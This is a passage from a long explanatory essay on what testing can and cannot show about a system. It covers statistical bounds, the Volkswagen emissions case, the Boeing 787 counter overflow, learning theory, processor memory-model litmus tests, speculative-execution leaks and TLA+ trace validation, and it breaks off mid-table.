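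Kalra and Paddock's figures assume that nothing changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one of the researchers behind the conservative Bayesian work defended such calculations, arguing that a claim is far too optimistic if it fails even when every mile counts as relevant. The researcher added that nobody builds a car without taking precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier confidence.

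### Tests that resemble use

The probability p refers to a particular way of choosing inputs. An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. A clean record supports a claim about future use only if the tests follow the operational profile of that use. The consultant's year at the office door consists mostly of staff entering 1-2-3, so it is evidence of how the lock responds to staff, but very little evidence of how it responds to burglars.

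A tester can correct for a difference between testing and use if she knows that no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing. The probability of failure in use is then at most c times the probability in testing, so after n trials without failure the bound becomes 3c/n. A burglar who knows the master code enters it every time, which makes it a million times as likely as in random testing. After three million clean trials, the corrected bound is 1, so the record doesn't rule out a failure on every attempt by this burglar. No such c exists if some input can occur in use but never in testing.

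Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that could recognise an official emissions test. According to the agency, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Nobody needs to steer in the laboratory, because the car drives on rollers. The software ran the emission controls in full during tests but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

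Repeating the laboratory test a thousand times would have tightened the 3/n bound, and the bound would have been correct for cars on rollers. But it would not have applied to cars on the road, because the software made the outcome depend on whether a test was under way. Testing more cars on rollers would not have helped, for the same reason.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the high emissions in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The earlier laboratory results were equally consistent with a car that was always clean and one that was clean only during the test.

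## Why do several models fit the same observations, and how can one choose?

By Moore's argument, a keypad lock can follow the three-state table in every test so far and then behave differently. The change could come at any later key press, so infinitely many models fit any finite record, which philosophers call underdetermination.

Most people would reject a model with such a sudden change as contrived, but it is hard to say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) discusses a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. For a chosen time t, a thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that people have examined before t is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines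 before t.

"Grue" looks artificial to us because its definition mentions a time, but "green" would look artificial to someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours. She would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards.

### An aircraft that worked for 248 days

In a directive in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to shut down the electrical power of every Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days. Each of the aircraft's four main generators has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. Because all four units run the same software, they enter this mode together if they were switched on at the same time, and the aircraft loses all its alternating current, even in flight.

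The directive doesn't give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit variable is the obvious guess. Such a variable can hold whole numbers up to 2³¹ − 1. If it goes up by one every hundredth of a second, it overflows after 2³¹ hundredths of a second, or 248.55 days.

This is a real case of grue, with "running" in place of green, "shut down" in place of blue, and about 248 days as t. Every run shorter than that fitted a model in which the units run forever. If crews had switched their aircraft off once a week, a thousand aircraft could have flown for decades without revealing the fault.

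Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. In *Overflow triggering AC power cut-off in Boeing 787*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Mentré (2015) noted that it had never happened on a real aircraft and argued that automatic overflow checks would have prevented it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software for the units.

### What the program text adds

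An engineer who can read the program doesn't have to wait 248 days to discover the shutdown. If one line adds 1 to a signed 32-bit variable every hundredth of a second, and nothing resets it, she can calculate when it will overflow. A checking tool can find the same problem by calculating which values each variable can take. She can therefore work out a single shutdown time from the program text, even though the recorded behaviour is consistent with a shutdown at any time after the record ends. Like a correctness proof, her conclusion assumes that the compiler and the chip behave as she expects.

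Large programs are much harder to analyse. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, calculate that a program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Testing them all at one path a second would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner add that running the software for a long time and recording its errors covers only a tiny share of the paths, and that statistics about those runs may not apply to the rest of the software.

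With this many paths, exhaustive testing can't provide certainty, but other methods don't need to check every path. The proof about the lock's program covered infinitely many digit sequences in a few sentences. The 3/n bound doesn't depend on the number of paths either, because the randomness comes from how the tester draws her inputs. Even trying every path once would not have exposed the 787's fault, since the units could run the same line of code two billion times before it caused trouble.

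Symons and Horner also give a formal argument that no method can verify all software of interest in a finite time. Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts already rules out a general algorithm, but they want an argument that doesn't rely on it. They use "model" as logicians do, for a structure in which a given set of statements is true. In their account, a program satisfies a specification only if every model of the specification corresponds to some model of the program. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a specification that includes basic arithmetic has infinitely many different models. Checking each one takes at least some minimum time, so checking them all would take infinite time.

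A reviewer objected that the theorem's models contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, which engineers don't have in mind when they specify arithmetic. Symons and Horner reply that a specification could in principle include them. They also offer a version meant to use only the ordinary numbers. It starts from one of Kurt Gödel's statements G that the axioms neither prove nor refute, adds G to one model and its negation to another, and repeats the process. But G is either true or false for the ordinary numbers with the usual addition and multiplication, so one model in each pair must still contain extra numbers.

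A more basic weakness of the argument is that it assumes somebody has to check each model separately, when a single proof from the axioms holds in all of their models. The argument therefore doesn't show that a particular program with arithmetic is impossible to verify, although Turing's result still rules out a single algorithm that can verify all programs.

### Settling on the right model without knowing it

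In 1967, Mark Gold asked whether a learner could arrive at the right model even if she could never confirm it. In *Language identification in the limit*, the learner receives examples one at a time and names a model after each. She succeeds if she makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then keeps to the right model, even if she doesn't know when she has reached it.

For a deterministic lock with a reliable reset, the learner can do this by listing all finite tables in order of size and, after each experiment, choosing the first one that fits every result so far. Suppose the first correct table is number 5,000. Each of the 4,999 tables before it disagrees with the lock on some sequence of digits, so if she eventually tries every sequence, she will discard them all and settle on number 5,000. But she can't tell when she has reached the correct table, because whichever table she has chosen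 might be wrong about a sequence she hasn't tried.

Gold also proved a negative result about learners who see only positive examples, meaning examples of what a system can do and none of what it can't. The log of a nondeterministic system contains only positive examples. If the door stays shut, the log doesn't show whether it could have opened.

Suppose some faulty locks occasionally open by themselves. Lock 1 can do this only at the first key press after a restart, lock 2 only at the first two, and so on. Another lock, with no number, can do so at any key press. Suppose also that a learner can identify every numbered lock. A teacher shows her runs of lock 1 until she guesses lock 1, then runs of lock 2 until she guesses lock 2, and so on. The unnumbered lock could have produced all of these runs, and the teacher can choose them so that each of its finite runs eventually appears. The learner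 then never stops changing her guess, even though she is given a complete set of examples of the unnumbered lock. So no learner can identify all of these locks from their runs alone.

The numbered locks and the unnumbered one each need only finitely many states. *Language generation in the limit* notes that Gold's result holds even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognise. Many cognitive scientists have used the result to argue that children must have some innate knowledge of language, although Johnson (2004) remarks that views differ about what it shows.

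Positive examples can be enough if the learner considers a narrower class of models. Particle physicists, for example, observe which reactions happen and must infer which can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method by Schulte that chooses the conservation laws that permit every observed reaction and forbid as many others as possible. On the known data, the chosen laws make the same predictions as the conservation of electric charge and four other quantities in physicists' standard theory. Conservation laws that permit the observed reactions must also permit some that nobody has observed, so the strictest laws don't just list the observations, as the strictest model of a lock uselessly does.

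A learner can even arrive at the right answer to some questions that no finite run can confirm or refute. Suppose people use a keypad forever, and it either misreads only finitely many entries or reads only finitely many correctly. Any finite record is consistent with both possibilities. But a learner who switches answers whenever more than 70 per cent of the entries so far favour the other one will eventually settle on the right answer.

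William James wrote that "no bell tolls" when science has found the truth. *Means-Ends Epistemology* describes this kind of convergence as a fallibilist ideal, in which people settle on the truth but may never be certain that they have. Converging this way is better than refusing to go beyond the record, because someone who refuses will never conclude that the lock follows the table, even if it does.

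However, convergence is little help to someone who has to decide today, because a learner who gives absurd answers for a century and then switches to Gold's method also converges. For an airline, the observation that corrects the model might be an accident. If the number of states has a known limit, the learner can stop once her model passes a complete test suite.

### The case for simpler models

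Listing the tables by size means preferring the simplest one that fits. Jorma Rissanen's principle of minimum description length makes a similar preference precise for data that may contain errors. It recommends the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help.

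A three-state table for the lock has 30 entries, each with six possible values, so describing it takes about 78 bits. An eight-state table takes 320 bits. If both fit the record perfectly, the smaller one is preferable because its description is 242 bits shorter.

Suppose the record contains a million key presses, and the door opened once after 907856. The consultant can keep the three-state table and list this opening as an exception. Recording its position takes about 20 bits, far fewer than the 242 extra bits the larger table needs. By this count, she should switch to the eight-state table only at the thirteenth such opening. That threshold is too high for a deterministic lock with a reliable log, where a single opening refutes the smaller table. But if the log contains occasional errors, it makes sense to tolerate some exceptions.

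One reason to prefer short descriptions is that there are few of them, and a wrong model from a small class is unlikely to fit a long random record by luck, as the earlier bound with ln|H| shows. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, provides another reason by giving every program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The programs are written so that the weights add up to at most 1.

In a simplified version for deterministic systems, the learner predicts each output by a majority vote of all programs that fit the record so far, using these weights. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight is eliminated. After m mistakes at most 2⁻ᵐ is left, but the right program, which has K bits, keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so m can't be larger than K. If a 320-bit program describes the lock, the learner makes at most 320 mistakes, however long she continues. This bound doesn't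 limit when the mistakes happen, and one could come on day 248. For general programs she can't carry out the vote, because no algorithm can determine which programs will ever produce an output.

The main objection is that the length of a description depends on the language. Suppose the consultant's language has a short phrase for "also opens after the master code". Adding 907856 to the three-state table then takes about 20 bits for the digits and a few for the phrase. In this language, the lock with the master code becomes the better description at the second unexpected opening instead of the thirteenth.

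Defenders of simplicity can reply that the choice of language matters less as the data grow, because any program in one general-purpose language can run in another with an interpreter whose length doesn't depend on the program. But the interpreter may take more bits than the consultant's whole record. The protection against lucky fits holds for any language chosen before the data come in, but only for data like those in the sample, so short flights don't support a prediction about day 249.

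The 787 shows how much the choice of language affects which hypothesis is simpler. In English, "the units keep running" is shorter than "the units run for 248 days and then shut down". In machine code, overflow is the simpler hypothesis, because incrementing a 32-bit counter takes a single instruction, while a counter that never overflows needs extra code and memory that can grow without limit. Knowing how a device was built helps in choosing a language in which its likely faults have short descriptions.

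Another argument for predicting green emeralds doesn't depend on language. Suppose the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green, or that they are all grue for some time t. Someone who predicts green until a blue emerald appears will end up right in every case and will change her mind at most once. Someone who always predicts that the next emerald will be blue will never reach the truth if they are all green. A speaker of the grue language would have to agree, since the argument depends only on how often people change their minds and whether they end up right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning favours grue for some other sets of possibilities.

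### Which part is wrong?

A model can also disagree with a record because the record is wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

Suppose the log shows that the door opened after the digits 907856. The lock may have a master code, or the recorder may have missed someone pressing 1, 2 and 3 afterwards. The door sensor's clock may also be slow, so that the log gives the wrong time for the opening. Or the test harness, the program that enters the digits and checks the outputs, may have sent different digits from those it logged.

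*The Epistemology of Validation and Verification Testing* (Maibaum, 2005) compares three philosophers' responses to a mismatch between theory and observation. Karl Popper would discard the theory. Imre Lakatos observed that people don't give up a theory they have worked hard on because of one mismatch, and instead add a hypothesis to explain it away. Rudolf Carnap held that the fault could lie in the theory or in assumptions about the method and instruments, and that agreement raises a theory's degree of confirmation. Lakatos's description fits much engineering practice, but this practice is risky because one can rescue any model by loosening it until it permits the recorded observations.

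Angius and Stefaneas raise the same problem for software. Testing alone can't show whether a failure comes from the hardware or from a faulty line of code. If the program has a correctness proof, the hardware is the more likely cause. A tester can also run the same program on a different machine.

Angius (2014), in *The problem of justification of empirical hypotheses in software testing*, treats tests as experiments that try to falsify hypotheses about a program. He compares several testing practices, including repeating a computation independently and planting known faults, with the ways scientists distinguish valid results from invalid ones. The lock's tester could add the master code 111111 to a copy of the lock and check that her harness detects it. If it doesn't, a clean record from the real lock is little evidence that the lock has no such fault.

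To check the suspicious opening, she can enter 907856 several more times with a camera pointed at the keypad. If the door opens every time, a missed key press is no longer a plausible explanation. Relying on the camera also requires assumptions, but it is unlikely to fail in the same way as the recorder.

Duhem's problem applies to successful tests as well. If a harness restarts the 787's control units before each test, the counter never comes close to overflowing, and the tests pass partly because of the restarts. Angius calls the rules for choosing test inputs "theory-laden", meaning that they depend on prior ideas about the software. A tester who expects faults in rarely used branches will choose inputs that reach those branches, and may never think to leave the units running for months.

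Angius and Stefaneas describe how engineers propose a model, test its predictions and refine it until it predicts well enough. In their account, the model's hypotheses gain support when attempts to falsify them fail. This describes the practice accurately, but several models can still fit the same observations. They acknowledge that when testers delete a suspected failure from a model because no test has produced it, the failure could still occur later.

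### Which hypothesis did the test support?

The framework Maibaum developed with Armando Haeberer treats a specification as a scientific theory. Observers describe finite evidence in a limited language of inputs and outputs, while the theory also includes hidden states and infinite behaviours. Maibaum quotes the philosopher Clark Glymour's warning that "an infinity of incompatible hypotheses may obviously be consistent with the evidence".

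The usual method is to derive a prediction from a hypothesis and compare it with what happens. Cengarle and Haeberer, in *A formal approach to specification-based black-box testing*, point out that this makes hypotheses too easy to support. Suppose the tests agree with the hypothesis that the lock follows the table for the first six digits after a restart. They agree equally well with the hypothesis that the lock does this and also has a forty-digit master code. If successful predictions were enough to support a hypothesis, the tests would support the master code too.

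They recommend Glymour's "bootstrap" strategy instead. The tester uses the evidence and parts of the theory to calculate a value for every quantity in the hypothesis, then checks whether those values satisfy the hypothesis. Further conditions require the hypothesis to constrain each of those quantities.

For example, an engineer might suspect that a 787 control unit shuts down when its count reaches 2³¹. If she is right, T = 2³¹ × d, where T is the time until shutdown and d is the time between counts. She measures T in a long laboratory run and d by watching the counter for a minute. If T is 248.55 days and d is a hundredth of a second, the equation holds. If d were a thousandth of a second, it would fail, because the unit should have shut down after about 25 days. By contrast, the tests of six-digit entries don't determine whether the lock opens after forty digits, so they don't support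 a forty-digit code.

The bootstrap strategy helps identify which hypothesis a test bears on, but it can't show that untested cases resemble the tested ones. Cengarle and Haeberer accept that treating a success as confirmation requires either infinitely many experiments or a uniformity hypothesis like those in Bougé's theory of testing.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a claim if they agree with it and if the test that produced them would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. She calls such a test severe.

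The following compares three clean records of the lock by the chance that each would have exposed a randomly chosen master code.

| Evidence | Chance of exposing a six-digit code | Chance of exposing a seven-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| A year of watching the office door | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Three million random six-digit trials | 95 per cent | Zero |
| The complete test suite for k = 5 | 100 per cent | About 36 per cent |

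The year of observations at the door hardly tests for a master code, because staff would have entered the same digits whether or not one existed. The random trials are a severe test for six-digit codes, but they can't reveal a longer code because the tester restarts the lock after six digits. The only seven-digit sequences in the complete suite are those that begin with 1 or 2 or end in 2 or 3.

No finite set of tests is a severe test of the claim that the lock has no master code of any length, so a tester who follows Mayo's criterion has reason to make a narrower claim, such as that the lock has no six-digit master code. Bayesian critics object that the criterion ignores how plausible the claim was before testing. But even a critic who uses priors needs to know how likely the tests were to reveal a master code if one existed.

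Running the 787's units for 100 days is a severe test of the claim that they last 100 days after being switched on, but not of the claim that they last a year. An engineer who has read the code can test the one-year claim better by setting the counter to one minute before overflow and waiting to see what happens.

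## What did testing reveal about formal models of processors?

People who test processors use litmus tests, which are tiny programs designed so that a particular result would contradict a particular model. They run each one millions or billions of times to make rare results easier to see.

Most litmus tests concern memory. A modern processor has several cores that share one memory, and each core runs its own sequence of instructions, called a thread. A memory model specifies which values a read may return, including values written by other threads (*Memory DisOrder*, 2026).

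### The store-buffering test

The simplest memory model, sequential consistency, permits only results that could occur if the threads' instructions ran one at a time, with each thread's own instructions in order. *x86-TSO*, by Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, says that almost all research on verifying concurrent programs had assumed sequential consistency.

Suppose that x and y both start at 0, and two threads run these instructions.

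| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| write x = 1 | write y = 1 |
| read y | read x |

The two threads' instructions can interleave in six ways. In two of them, one thread finishes before the other starts, so the first thread to run reads 0 and the other reads 1. In the other four, both threads write before either reads, so both read 1. Sequential consistency therefore does not allow both threads to read 0.

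On ordinary Intel and AMD processors, both reads sometimes return 0, and a single such run refutes sequential consistency for that machine. The usual explanation is that each core puts its writes in a queue, called a store buffer, so that it doesn't have to wait for memory. Both threads can then read the old values from memory while the new ones are still in the queues. *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025) lists this outcome as allowed on x86, Arm and RISC-V processors. An Apple M1 produced it more than a million times in 600 million runs.

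Other outcomes are much harder to produce. Sewell and colleagues also ran a variant with an extra write in the middle of each thread. They saw two zeros on only one kind of machine, four times in 3.2 billion runs. If they had stopped after 100 million runs, they would have had about an 88 per cent chance of seeing none.

An allowed outcome might never appear in testing. The test may not get the processor's buffers and caches into the right state at the right moment, or the chip being tested may be unable to produce the outcome even though another chip in the same family can. So the absence of an outcome from a long series of runs doesn't show that it is forbidden.

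### Intel's principles and the x86 processors

Programmers who write locks and operating systems need to know which outcomes to expect. For a long time, Intel described its memory model only in informal prose. In 1999, Linux developers exchanged 119 messages about whether a program could release a lock with a faster instruction, and apparently settled the question only with help from Intel staff.

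In August 2007, Intel published eight principles with ten litmus tests as examples. Sewell and colleagues turned the principles into a formal model called x86-CC. In November 2008, Paul Loewenstein sent them a test, now known as n6, that proved the model wrong.

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| write x = 1 | write y = 2 |
| read x | write x = 2 |
| read y | |

An Intel Core 2 Duo can finish this test with x = 1 in memory after thread 1 has read x as 1 and y as 0. If the threads took turns, thread 1 would have to read y before thread 2 wrote to y, and therefore before thread 2 wrote x = 2. The final value of x would then be 2.

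Store buffers explain the result. Thread 2 puts y = 2 in its buffer. Thread 1 puts x = 1 in its own buffer, reads x from there and reads y = 0 from memory. Thread 2 then buffers x = 2 and sends both its writes to memory. Thread 1's write arrives last and changes x from 2 to 1.

Intel revised its text in 2008. The new version permitted n6 but introduced a different problem, as the following comparison of three outcomes shows.

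| Outcome | Intel's 2007 text | Intel's 2008 text | x86-TSO | Seen on real processors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two threads see two other threads' writes in opposite orders | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | No |
| n6 | forbidden | allowed | allowed | Yes |
| Two threads write to x, and each then reads the other's value | forbidden | allowed, apparently by accident | forbidden | No |

The 2007 text was unsound because it forbade something that processors do. It was probably also imprecise, since it allowed the first outcome even though nobody had seen it and some Java implementations apparently relied on it never happening.

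In 2009, Owens, Sarkar and Sewell stopped trying to formalise Intel's principles and proposed x86-TSO in *A Better x86 Memory Model*. In this model each thread has a first-in, first-out queue of pending writes. A thread that reads a location gets its own latest pending write to that location, or the value in shared memory if it has none pending. A fence instruction makes the thread wait until its queue is empty. Apart from the queues, all threads see the same memory.

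The researchers chose x86-TSO partly because it fits the outcomes in the table, so its agreement with them doesn't test the model. They also ran other litmus tests on the Intel and AMD machines they had, and the results matched the model. Separately, they checked their formal description of what single instructions do against 4,600 random examples, and all of them agreed. They could also explain why the faster way of releasing a lock is safe. The queue empties in order, so everything a thread wrote while it held the lock reaches memory before the release does.

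The model's requirement that every write eventually reach memory has much weaker support. Sewell and colleagues include it tentatively, although Intel's and AMD's documents don't state it. They call it hard to test and rely on assurances that it holds for AMD processors. It is a liveness property, so no finite run could have refuted it.

### Is the chip wrong, or the model?

IBM's Power chips and the ARM chips in phones reorder memory accesses far more freely than x86 processors do. In *Herding Cats* (2013), Alglave, Maranget and Tautschnig wrote a single model for both. They tested it by running thousands of automatically generated litmus tests on three generations of Power machines and nine ARM-based systems from Nvidia, Qualcomm, Apple and Samsung.

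| | Power | ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 8,117 | 9,761 |
| Tests with an outcome that the model forbids but a chip produced | 0 | 1,500 |
| Tests with an outcome that the model allows but no chip produced | 1,182 | 1,820 |

No test on Power chips contradicted the model. An earlier model forbade an outcome that Power chips produce, although its designers had worked with an IBM engineer. Alglave and colleagues remark that an architect may not realise all the consequences of a design.

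The third row isn't evidence against the model. For example, IBM allows a thread's write to take effect before an earlier read, but none of the Power chips did this in the tests. A processor architecture covers future chips as well as present ones, so its model has to permit behavior that no current chip shows.

The 1,500 ARM tests were harder to interpret. Each one showed a mismatch between the model and at least one chip, but not which was wrong. Alglave and colleagues considered what ARM had acknowledged, what its designers intended, and which existing software would stop working if the model permitted the outcome, and they reached different conclusions in three of the cases.

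| Outcome on an ARM chip | Frequency | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thread reads the same location twice and gets the newer value first | 1 in 9,500 runs | Chip error | ARM acknowledged the bug in 2011 |
| A thread sees a "message ready" flag but then reads the old message, after extra accesses to the flag | 1 in 1.2 million runs | Model error | ARM's designers wanted to allow it |
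| A similar failure with a different pattern of accesses to the flag | 1 in 400 million runs | Probably a chip error | Allowing it would break compiled C++ programs |

The frequencies would not have shown which behaviour was the bug, since the acknowledged bug was over a hundred times as common as the behaviour the designers wanted. One of the memory models for Sun's Sparc processors officially allowed the first outcome, so it is not wrong on every processor.

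The second case also had a plausible mechanism. A thread that has just written to the flag can read that value back from its own queue. Nothing later can change the value, so the chip can safely treat the read as finished before the write has finished.

Alglave and colleagues therefore loosened the model to permit such early reads. They also set aside outcomes caused by the acknowledged bug. After these changes, 31 tests still contradicted the model, down from 1,500, so the looser model could still be refuted.

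They believed that the remaining 31 were chip errors too, but planned to ask ARM to confirm this. They considered whether the acknowledged bug might have upset the test program itself, which also relies on shared memory, but that would not easily explain why some failures appeared only on Nvidia's Tegra 3. They did not regard their ARM model as definitive, and they wondered whether a chip without the acknowledged bug could produce the early reads.

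The litmus tests found mismatches between the models and ARM chips, but people had to decide what the chips were supposed to do before they could tell whether a chip or a model was wrong. ARM's documents weren't precise enough to settle this, so the researchers were partly describing the chips and partly helping to write their specification.

### Getting more out of a zero

Apple's M-series processors can run each thread under either Arm's memory model or one like x86-TSO, which helps them run programs written for Intel chips. Apple has not specified what happens when threads of both kinds share memory. In *Do Apple M-Series Processors Enforce the Compound Memory Model?*, Nagarajan (2026) proposed that each thread keeps the ordering rules of its own mode, and ran 936 litmus tests 600 million times each on an M1 and an M2. Neither machine produced an outcome that his model forbids.

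To make these zeros informative, he paired each automatically generated test of a forbidden outcome with a control. In one test, thread 1 writes a message and then a flag, with a barrier instruction between them to keep the writes in order. Thread 2 reads the flag and then the message. The control omits the barrier, so thread 2 may read the new flag but the old message. If that outcome appears in the control but never in the test, the barrier probably prevented it. If it appears in neither, Nagarajan reports that the test did not exercise the rule.

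This applies Mayo's severity requirement, which some tests did not meet. Neither machine let a write overtake an earlier read in any test, so there was no control for the rule on that ordering. Nagarajan relied instead on an argument about how engineers usually build cores.

He also found that some outcomes the model allows never appeared. One involved an instruction that swaps a new value into memory, followed by an ordinary read. In 600 million runs, the read never overtook the swap's write, which suggested that the chips enforce an extra rule. When he ran the test 100 billion times on the M2, the read overtook the write 34 times under macOS and 4 times under Linux. Even at the macOS rate, there is about an 82 per cent chance that this would not happen in 600 million runs.

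Most of those runs could not have produced the outcome, because it requires both threads to execute their instructions at almost the same moment. In 25 billion runs on a third machine, an M2 Max, Nagarajan counted only about 3.2 million in which the threads overlapped, and the outcome appeared in 12 of them. The 3/n bound on failures per run is still correct, but we can learn little from it about what happens when the threads overlap.

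Testing more than one chip also helped. In one test, a thread on the M1 never read back its own write before other threads could see it, but this happened 78 times on the M2. Nagarajan writes that if he had tested only the M1, his description of the machines would have included a rule forbidding it.

Nagarajan's model still conflicts with tests run around 2024 on an M1 under macOS, which reported two outcomes that the model forbids. He ran both tests 600 million times on each machine under Linux and saw neither outcome. If the earlier reports were accurate, they refute the model. The earlier setup used a third-party extension to switch threads between modes, while his checks each thread's mode before the test. A thread in the wrong mode could explain the earlier reports, but Nagarajan doesn't claim to have shown this.

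### Spectre and Meltdown

All these models describe which values a program can read, but not how long the reading takes. Owens and colleagues acknowledged this in 2009, writing that a processor's hidden optimisations have no effects visible to programmers, "except perhaps via performance observations".

In January 2018, researchers published two kinds of attack that use such observations. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next, such as which way a branch will go, and starts work before it knows whether the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results and leaves the registers and memory as the instruction-set manual requires. But the discarded work may have brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory close to the core. Later accesses to that data are faster, so someone who times them can work out what the discarded instructions touched, and can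 learn about a secret if what they touched depended on it.

The program in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) read a victim program's entire memory this way, and a JavaScript version read data belonging to the browser that ran it. *Meltdown* (2018) describes a related attack on Intel processors that let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second without exploiting any software bug.

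Neither attack shows that the instruction-set model was wrong about the values in registers and memory. The mistake was to infer from it that programs could not learn each other's secrets. The model supports the claim that no instruction returns another program's secret value, but an attacker can infer that value by measuring how long operations take.

Before the discovery, the researcher Anders Fogh had suspected that work discarded by the processor might expose the operating system's memory. He tested this and got a negative result. The result was accurate for the experiments he ran, but millions of devices were vulnerable.

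### Models of leakage

Researchers have since added leakage to the models. A leakage contract describes, for each instruction, what an attacker may learn from its side effects and which wrong guesses the processor may make. For example, a contract might permit the attacker to learn which memory addresses a program uses in normal execution, but not those touched only by work the processor discards.

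A single run can't violate such a contract, because one measurement doesn't show whether a different secret would have produced the same one. The tester has to compare two runs. Let C(p, d) be the information that the contract permits program p to reveal when its data are d, and let H(p, d, s) be what an attacker can measure when the processor starts in internal state s. The processor complies with the contract if, for all p, d, d′ and s,

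C(p, d) = C(p, d′) implies H(p, d, s) = H(p, d′, s).

In words, if the contract treats two inputs as indistinguishable, the attacker must not be able to distinguish them either.

Suppose a program looks up entry y in a table only if y is less than 10. For y = 20 and y = 30, the lookup never happens in normal execution, so the contract above permits no difference between them. A processor that mispredicts the comparison may start the lookup anyway and access a different part of the cache in each case. An attacker who measures the cache can then tell 20 from 30, so the processor violates the contract.

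Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) built *Revizor*, a tool that searches for such pairs on commercial Intel chips. It generates random short programs and random inputs, and uses an emulator to find inputs that the contract treats as indistinguishable. It then runs each program with those inputs on the real chip and compares the traces left in the cache. Because the tool only compares traces with each other and doesn't have to predict them, the tester needs no model of the chip's internal design.

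The researchers started with a strict contract and loosened it each time the chip violated it. On a chip from Intel's Skylake family, a contract under which discarded work reveals nothing failed within minutes because of a form of Spectre. They permitted that leak and found a second known one, on a chip with the patch for it switched off. When they permitted both, they found a new variant. They also found that a Coffee Lake chip violated an assumption behind some proposed defences, that a write doesn't change the cache until the processor has committed to it.

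On average, the tool found each of four known kinds of leak in under two hours. Random testing found them quickly because many different programs expose these kinds of leak, and the tester needs only one such program. It would be much less effective against a leak that requires one particular long sequence of instructions.

The comparison can show a false leak because of noise or because the processor makes a guess in one run but not in the other. It can also miss a real leak if the processor never makes the relevant wrong guess during the test. *Revizor* therefore runs many inputs in sequence, so that each one sets up the processor's internal state for the next in a repeatable way.

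Later tools apply the method more widely. *AMuLeT* (2025) uses it to test proposed defences while they are still designs. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) uses it to test whether information leaks between programs, virtual machines and the operating system. The researchers found four new leaks and many known ones on six x86 processors, with only two false alarms.

Other researchers derive a contract from the processor instead of writing it first. Ideally the contract is sound and precise, permitting exactly the leaks that the attacker can observe. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) seeks such contracts for processors whose designs are public. According to *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026), researchers have also proved that a few small open-source processors satisfy given contracts, though the proofs cover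 the designs, not manufactured chips.

Every contract also depends on what the attacker can measure. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025), for instance, assumes an attacker who sees only how many clock cycles a program takes. A processor could pass every test against that attacker and still leak information through its power consumption.

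*Memory DisOrder* presents the reordering of memory accesses as a way to extract information without a timer, so removing the attacker's clock may not stop leaks. A memory model specifies which reorderings can happen but not how often they do. If one program's activity changes how often another program's accesses change order, the second program can learn something about the first by running litmus tests and counting the results.

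## How are models of distributed software checked against recorded runs?

A litmus test has only a few instructions, so researchers can work out every result that a memory model permits before they run the test. This is harder for distributed software, which runs on several computers that coordinate by sending messages. A single run can have thousands of steps, and messages may arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all. But developers have the source code, so they can add code that records what the program does during a run. They can then use trace validation, which checks whether a model permits the recorded traces.

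### Matching a log to a model

*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how to check a model written in TLA+ against recorded runs of a distributed program.

1. Developers add logging commands to the program at points where it completes something that counts as a step in the model, such as sending a message or saving data to disk.
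2. They translate between the program and the model. Each log entry has a time, and can also give the name of the matching action in the model and the new values of the model's variables.
3. They run the program, and a script merges the logs from all the computers into one trace.
4. They write a restricted copy of the model that can take a step only if it agrees with the next line of the trace.
5. A model checker, which is a program that explores the states a model can reach, searches the restricted copy for a path that uses every line.

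The trace passes if the model checker finds at least one path through the model that matches it. If there is none, developers start searching for the problem at the line of the trace where the longest match ends.

### An election with three computers

Many distributed programs use a method called Raft to keep copies of the same data on several computers. The computers elect a leader, which sets the order of changes. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each term should have at most one leader. A simple model of the election has three actions.

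- Stand: a computer becomes a candidate in a later term than any it has taken part in, and votes for itself.
- Vote: a computer votes for a candidate, provided that it has not yet voted in the candidate's term.
- Win: a candidate with votes from a majority becomes the leader for that term.

Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that Raft also requires a computer to vote only for a candidate whose data are at least as up to date as its own. The simple model leaves out this condition.

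Suppose computers A, B and C produce the following trace, and the program doesn't log votes.

| Line | Event |
|---|---|
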